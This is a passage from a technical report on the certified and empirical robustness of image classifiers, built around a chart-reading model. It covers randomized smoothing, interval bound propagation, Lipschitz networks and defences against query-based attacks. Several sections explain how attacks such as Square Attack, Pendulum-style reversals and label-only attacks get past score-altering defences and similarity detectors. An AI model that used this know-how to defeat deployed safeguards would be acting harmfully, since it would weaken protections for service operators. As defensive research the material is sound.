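Noise of 0.25 is 64 brightness levels, and an ordinary classifier does badly on copies this noisy because it never saw such images in training. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, but a team can also keep an existing classifier and clean each noisy copy before classifying it. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one classifier. Diffusion purification also cleans images before classification, but it has no guarantee without the vote and the bound.

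A diffusion model can serve as the denoiser if its noise level matches the one used for smoothing. In the notation used for DiffPure, this means choosing the stage at which (1 − a)/a = σ². Noise of 0.25 becomes 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 and a = 0.8. The procedure multiplies the noisy copy by √a, removes all the estimated noise in a single step, and classifies the result. It uses a single step because running the usual many steps for each of 100,000 copies would take far too long.

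A single denoising step leaves errors in the image that can confuse the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used gradients to find noise that made the cleaned images especially hard to classify, then trained the classifier on those images. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.2 percent with the original classifier, 57.0 percent after training on randomly chosen noise, and 62.8 percent with their method.

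The best noise level also differs from image to image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second network to select a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each image. The selected level must not change within the certified radius, so they smooth the second network too and report the smaller of the two radii. With 10,000 noisy copies, this took 22.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

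The adaptive method beat the best earlier method of its kind at most radii. Compared with the best fixed noise level, it did worse at small radii and better at large ones. At a radius of 0.5, fixed noise of 0.25 certified 57.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images and the adaptive method certified 45.3 percent. Fixed noise of 0.25 certifies nothing at a radius of 1, because 10,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 0.80. At a radius of 1.75, the adaptive method certified 8.8 percent of images, compared with 7.3 percent for fixed noise of 1.0.

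### Bound propagation

Other methods certify a network from its weights, without sampling. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take within an L-infinity budget, then computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W. The new centre is W times the old centre, plus any constant term, and the new half-width is |W| times the old half-width, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A unit that outputs zero for negative inputs raises any negative end of its range to zero. The label is certified if the lowest logit in the correct class's range is above the highest logit in every other class's range.

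For the chart with a score of 1.5, a budget of one brightness level gives a range from −1.07 to 4.07. That range includes negative scores, so there is no certificate. A budget of half a level gives a range from about 0.2 to 2.8, which is entirely positive and so certifies "rising".

The ranges are exact for this linear model but can become far too wide in a deep network. Suppose two units both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two units as if they varied independently. Over many layers, such errors can make the final ranges useless.

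Certified training therefore teaches the network to keep its ranges narrow, by minimising the worst loss that the ranges allow. Adversarial training uses the loss on one attacked image, which can be lower than the true worst case, while certified training uses a figure that can only be higher. Pure interval training costs a lot of clean accuracy, so recent methods combine the two. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, minimise

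(1 − α) × (difference from an adversarially trained teacher) + α × (interval loss),

where the difference compares the new network's probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the clean one. A larger α puts more weight on certification. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, copies the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs. Melis and colleagues found that copying outputs raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points compared with copying features.

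Oddly, training with tighter bounds tends to give worse results, apparently because they make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise. Many teams train with loose intervals and then certify the finished network with a slower, more precise verifier. Even so, De Palma describes the clean accuracy of the best networks certified for L-infinity changes as still far from ideal.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

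A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If L is known for the L2 norm, one run of the network gives the certificate

R = margin / (√2 × L).

The √2 accounts for one logit falling while another rises. For a model with a single score, the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on L, but this bound is very large for ordinary networks. Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. Scaling up the logits doesn't help, because it raises the margin and L by the same factor.

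Researchers instead build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal throughout training and mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the image sideways, which also doesn't stretch the input. This let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion weights.

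The attention layers used in transformers, and so in most vision-language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. For now, the method suits a small chart classifier better than a chatbot that reads charts.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

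All the certificates in this table are for the L2 norm. Hu and colleagues use Lipschitz constants, and the others use smoothing with a diffusion denoiser.

| Images and source | L2 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 70.5 | 45.3 |
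| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 75.2 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, Sun and colleagues | 1.0 | 74.0 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 79 | 64 |
| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2.0 | 68 | 40 |

Smoothing has improved a good deal since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives their 64 percent a margin of error of about nine points. They used 500 images for CIFAR-10. Smoothing certifies a much larger share of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 than Lipschitz networks do, but it needs thousands of runs for each certificate.

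These radii are small compared with the budgets in attack tests. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 1 spread evenly changes each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness level. Covering every change within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1, and the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would take 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, whereas the best adversarially trained network keeps 75 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because an L2 radius of 1.75 also covers much larger changes to a few pixels. Even so, a supplier's certified accuracy is almost meaningless without its norm and radius.

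### Changes and errors outside the certificate

A change larger than the radius may or may not flip the label, and the certificate gives no information either way.

Altering a chart's source data will usually push the image outside the certified radius. If a false price moves a black line by one pixel across 250 columns of a chart, up to 500 pixels switch between black and white, a change with an L2 norm of up to about 22. Certifying a chart reader against false data would require a radius measured in prices and a proof that includes the drawing software.

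A certificate also shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. Testers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, but a user with a new chart doesn't know the correct label. If a model labels a falling chart "rising" in 99 percent of noisy copies, smoothing with noise of 0.25 will certify that wrong label to a radius of 0.58.

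## Making repeated queries less useful to an attacker

A company that offers a classifier as an online service can make attacks that rely on repeated queries slower or more expensive by limiting the information in each reply, capping the number of images a customer may submit, and comparing new images with earlier ones. These measures don't remove the model's adversarial examples, so an attacker who has its weights can still find them directly.

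### Returning less detail

The simplest measure is to return a label without scores. On ImageNet networks, this seems to multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by at least five. It also removes information that honest customers use, for instance to decide which answers a person should check.

As a compromise, a service can return only the top label's probability, which hides the score of the second most likely label. This helps only modestly, because in Tariolle and Yger's tests, Square Attack still caused most images to be misclassified when it used only the correct class's probability.

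Rounding hides the most information when the model is confident. A service that rounds to two decimal places reports 1.00 until the true probability falls below 0.995, and until then the attacker gets no sign of progress. Rounding probably hinders SimBA more than Square Attack because SimBA takes small steps.

### Adding noise

A service can add random noise to the image before classifying it, as in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). It can also add noise to the numbers inside the network or to the final scores.

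Suppose a change to a chart lowers the margin by 0.01, and the noise in each reported margin has a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who knows the old margin exactly and queries the new chart once will see a fall only 58 percent of the time. Averaging n repeated queries divides the noise by √n, so 100 repeats give a standard error of 0.05/√100 = 0.005, and the attacker sees the fall 98 percent of the time. If the attacker also has to estimate the old margin from 100 noisy repeats, this drops to 92 percent.

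If an attacker repeats each query 100 times to average out noise in the classifier's output, a 1,000-step attack needs 100,000 queries. At Google's 2019 price, that raises the cost of the attack from $1.50 to $150. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) says that averaging could in theory remove the noise, but that the number of repeats needed is impractical.

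An attacker can often use far fewer repeats of each query than it would take to get every step right, because an attack can make progress even if many of its steps are wrong. With a fixed number of queries, more repeats also leave fewer steps. But some averaging helps an attack like Square Attack, which compares each new reading with the lowest so far, because one unusually low reading can make it reject real improvements for a long time.

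*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. "Feature noise" here means noise inside the network.

| Robust accuracy under Square Attack (%) | VGG19, input noise | VGG19, feature noise | ResNet-50, input noise | ResNet-50, feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, 5 repeats | 24.2 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 45.1 |
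| 1,000 queries, 10 repeats | 30.2 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 10,000 queries, 10 repeats | 3.2 | 23.1 | 13.3 | 21.1 |

With 1,000 queries, ten repeats worked better than five in three of the four cases. With 10,000 queries, the attack overcame most of the protection from input noise.

Adding noise to the input also causes mistakes on images that nobody has attacked. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) found that noise lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 0.8 points at a standard deviation of 0.01 and by 3.4 points at 0.02. Their defence avoids these mistakes by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number, which doesn't change the predicted label. With a multiplier between 0.5 and 10, the chart with a score of 1.5 might get a probability of 0.68 on one query and almost exactly 1 on the next.

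Random scaling resisted averaging better than input noise did. With up to 10,000 queries, averaging over ten repeats of each query raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5 to 55.5 percent against random scaling and from 56.8 to 82.7 percent against input noise. But averaging may be the wrong test of random scaling, because multiplying every logit by the same number leaves AutoAttack's logit ratio unchanged. A tester should also try an attack that uses that ratio.

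### Reshaping the scores

Another approach is to report misleading scores without using randomness, so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced a defence called AAA that does this. It divides the possible margins, measured in logits, into intervals of length 6 and reverses the direction of change inside each one. For true margins between 0 and 6, the reported margin is roughly

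6 − true margin.

If an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attack rejects a useful change. The label stays the same because the reported margin is still positive. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, AAA kept 80.6 percent accuracy after 2,500 Square Attack queries, compared with 0.1 percent for the undefended network.

An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for rising margins instead. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin follows a wave. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) presents an attack that switches between lowering and raising the margin whenever it stops making progress. On one ImageNet network, this attack cut accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 percent for AAA-sine and from 79.9 to 17.5 percent for the original version. Dashtbani and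 colleagues describe the same idea, which they call Pendulum.

Fu and colleagues' own defence breaks the curve into many short pieces, some rising and some falling, so that neither direction is reliable for long. They tested it against four versions of Square Attack, and the lowest accuracy on the same network was 66.3 percent, from a version that sometimes accepts a worse image on purpose. But that version is a poor attack, since it left even the undefended network with 61.5 percent accuracy. The defence therefore added less than five points against it, and a better-tuned version might do much more damage.

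### The Gradient Confusion Defense

The newest of these defences, from October 2026, also takes into account how the pixels affect the scores. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, replace the true probabilities ŷ with altered ones ỹ that approximately minimise

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩, subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5.

Here f is the true margin between the two leading classes and f̃ is the reported one. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The second condition limits the sum of the changes to the probabilities.

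For each image, the software computes how much each logit changes with each pixel, searches for suitable probabilities, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the most probable label has changed, it restores the original one. These steps add about 15 percent to the time per image.

Suppose the true probabilities for "rising", "falling" and "flat" are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. A useful perturbation changes them to 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02, so the margin between "rising" and "falling" drops from 0.62 to 0.54. The service might instead report 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 for the original image and 0.63, 0.35 and 0.02 for the perturbed one. The reported margin rises from 0.22 to 0.28, so the attacker discards the perturbation.

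Javeri and colleagues compared the defence with earlier ones on a CIFAR-10 network, limiting attacks to a perturbation budget of 0.05 (13 brightness levels) and 1,000 queries. The SignHunter attack estimates only the sign of each gradient value.

| Success in % (average queries when successful) | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.38 (112) | 98.97 (230) | 98.03 (186) |
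| Input noise | 80.52 (179) | 66.49 (233) | 41.47 (186) |
| Noise on the logits | 64.09 (114) | 38.83 (170) | 47.70 (158) |
| Random logit scaling | 47.31 (91) | 21.06 (111) | 25.11 (24) |
| AAA-sine | 43.41 (82) | 32.09 (177) | 38.08 (132) |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 30.71 (11) | 14.53 (72) | 28.12 (99) |

The average query count falls from 112 to 11 because it covers only successful attacks, not because the defence speeds up Square Attack. The images still misclassified are mostly ones for which the opening stripes or the first few squares are enough. A defence that only changes scores cannot prevent those errors.

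Comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons between papers. Dashtbani and colleagues tested the same kind of input noise with the same attack, budget, query limit and type of network, and measured 56.8 percent success instead of 80.5 percent.

The altered scores are also less useful to honest customers. On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. That average is above the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the software rescales the probabilities after the search. A change of 0.5 can turn probabilities of 0.80 and 0.18 into 0.55 and 0.43, so a customer who accepts only confident answers would have to choose a new threshold.

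### Checking the claim

The measured gradient directions do not fully explain such a large drop in success. For a very small random step, the chance that the reported margin moves the wrong way is the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees. In ten CIFAR-10 attacks, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, so about 15 percent of decisions would be wrong. On ImageNet, many angles were near 50 degrees, where 28 percent would be wrong. A step 50 degrees off still has 64 percent of the effect of a perfectly aimed one.

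Angles like these should slow an attack but would not stop it. The reported scores may also jump between similar images, because the software solves a new optimisation problem for each. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their angle measurements do not establish the cause. A test with 10,000 queries would help show whether the defence blocks attacks or only delays them.

Javeri and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.83 percent of images, a version that averages ten replies on 24.04 percent, and the Pendulum version on 30.12 percent. They report 30.12 percent as the worst case, but an attacker could use the plain attack, so the worst case is at least 33.83 percent.

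Neither adaptive attack suits this defence. The first averages ten replies for each image, but the defence always returns the same scores for the same image, so nine of the ten queries are wasted. If the general limit of 1,000 queries applied, this attack could try only 100 different images. The second, Pendulum, exploits the regular reversals in AAA. When the direction reported by this defence is less than 90 degrees off, reversing it moves the attack further from the correct direction. Tramèr and colleagues found that many earlier defence papers also used unsuitable adaptive attacks.

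Even with the plain attack included, the new defence has the lowest worst case of the three in that comparison. AAA-sine let through 40.53 percent and random scaling at least 36.19 percent. But including the plain attack reduces the lead over random scaling to at most a few points, and with 1,000 images, each rate has a margin of error of about three points.

The defence would help a two-class chart model less. With two classes, the paper's formula for the gradient of the reported margin always gives a positive multiple of the true gradient, so the defence can shrink the gradient but can't change its direction.

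### Attacks that ignore the scores

An attacker can always ignore the scores and use only the label. A defence that never changes a label therefore cannot protect a model better than returning labels alone would. Its advantage is that customers still get scores, although altered ones.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that AAA did not protect a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from SignFlip, a label-only attack. Under attack, the network had 20.4 percent accuracy with AAA and 20.5 percent with no defense. Adding noise to the input instead kept accuracy at 85.5 percent, because the noise can change the label near the decision boundary and so mislead the attack. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.7 to 93.5 percent.

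Label-only attacks do not always need thousands of queries, which is the reason Chen and colleagues give for playing down this gap. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, HopSkipJump fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on just under half the images within 1,000 queries. Javeri and colleagues tested defences against Square Attack with the same type of network, budget and query limit, and the best defence held the attack's success rate to 47.06 percent. The images differed, but an attacker facing that defence might do about as well by ignoring the scores and using only the labels.

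Score defences do not stop transfer attacks, because these attacks do not use the target's scores. A supplier who reports a low success rate for score-based attacks should therefore also report the rates for label-only and transfer attacks on the same images.

### Limiting queries

A limit on queries slows score-based and label-only attacks alike, but it has to be low to stop a strong one. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy under Square Attack without any defence:

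| Accuracy (%) | No attack | 100 queries | 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.8 | 39.4 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.1 | 52.3 | 9.3 |

100 queries were enough to make the network misclassify more than half of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. Many honest customers submit more than 100 images a day, so limiting all queries to that number would drive them away. An attacker could also get around the limit by opening several accounts. A limit on near-identical images would affect fewer honest customers, but the service first has to recognise such images.

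### Detecting runs of similar images

To attack one chart, an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different copies of it. Each copy may look normal by itself, so stateful detection records earlier queries and checks for runs of similar images.

Comparing each new image with all earlier ones pixel by pixel would take too long, so detectors compare fingerprints. Blacklight, a well-known detector from 2022, makes them roughly as follows:

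1. Round the brightness values coarsely. With steps of 50 levels, 130 and 138 both fall between 100 and 149, so a small perturbation often changes nothing.
2. Divide the rounded values into short windows and convert each window into a hash, a code that is practically unique to its contents.
3. Compare a sample of these codes with the stored ones, and flag the image if enough of them match.

The similarity threshold is the number of matches that triggers an alarm. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more images from honest users. The earliest detector of this kind compared images only within one account, so an attacker could avoid detection by dividing the queries among several accounts. Blacklight prevents this by using one database for all customers, but it can also link unrelated people who submit the same published chart.

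*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed a second check. Lee, Fang and Chang observed that an attack builds each query on earlier results, so the scores drift over time. Their detector uses fingerprints to group at least 15 similar images, then tracks the score of the first image's predicted class through the group.

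To look for drift, they use the Ljung–Box test, which computes

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ r_k² / (n − k).

Here n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. The detector raises an alarm when independent scores would produce a Q at least this large less than 2.5 percent of the time. If the test compared only neighbouring queries, 15 images would need a correlation of about 0.53 to raise the alarm. The service can run this check even if it returns only labels, because it still computes the scores.

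Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 stills from video cameras. They used five attacks, including Square Attack, SimBA and HopSkipJump, and the table gives averages over all five.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
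| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines the false-alarm rate in two ways, once as the share of honest queries that the detector flags and once as the share of flagged queries that are honest. A rate of 6 percent would mean 6,000 false alarms among 100,000 honest queries under the first definition, but six false alarms in every 100 alarms under the second.

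On average, the detector recognised an attack after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. This is early enough to interrupt most label-only attacks, but some score-based attacks finish sooner. The successful Square Attacks against the Gradient Confusion Defense took 11 queries on average, so a service that combined the two defences would still miss many of them.

Researchers have evaded earlier detectors of this kind, so a high detection rate against standard attacks does not show that a detector will stop an attacker who knows about it.

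### Honest images that look alike

Successive stills from a CCTV camera show the same street, so a detector that relies on similarity alone wrongly flags them as an attack. Lee and colleagues tested one such detector, Blacklight, on 100 series of 50 successive stills. With its usual settings, it flagged all 100 series in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. Their own detector flagged none, because the scores showed no significant drift.

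That result is encouraging, but it may not hold for every camera, because Lee and colleagues chose their similarity threshold using similar stills. Scores could drift without any attack if a camera films a street at dusk or a car park that slowly fills up.

The study did not include daily redraws of one chart, which are a harder case. A customer testing a trading idea might submit a year of charts in date order, each showing the last 15 days. Neighbouring charts would have 14 of their 15 days in common, as well as their axes, labels and white background. Blank windows have almost the same fingerprint on every chart, so even charts of different shares might match.

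The scores would probably drift as well, since a price trend builds up over several days. If each day had an independent and equal influence on the score, the scores of neighbouring charts would have a correlation of 14/15, or about 0.93. For a series of 50 images, a correlation of about 0.31 between neighbours is enough to trigger the alarm. An honest customer could therefore fail both checks.

A chart service could leave blank windows out of the fingerprints and set its threshold using real charts instead of photographs. After an alarm, it could withhold scores for that series until a person has looked at it, which would do less harm than closing the account. Before switching the detector on, the operator should run it on past queries from known customers, in their original order, and count how many it would have stopped.
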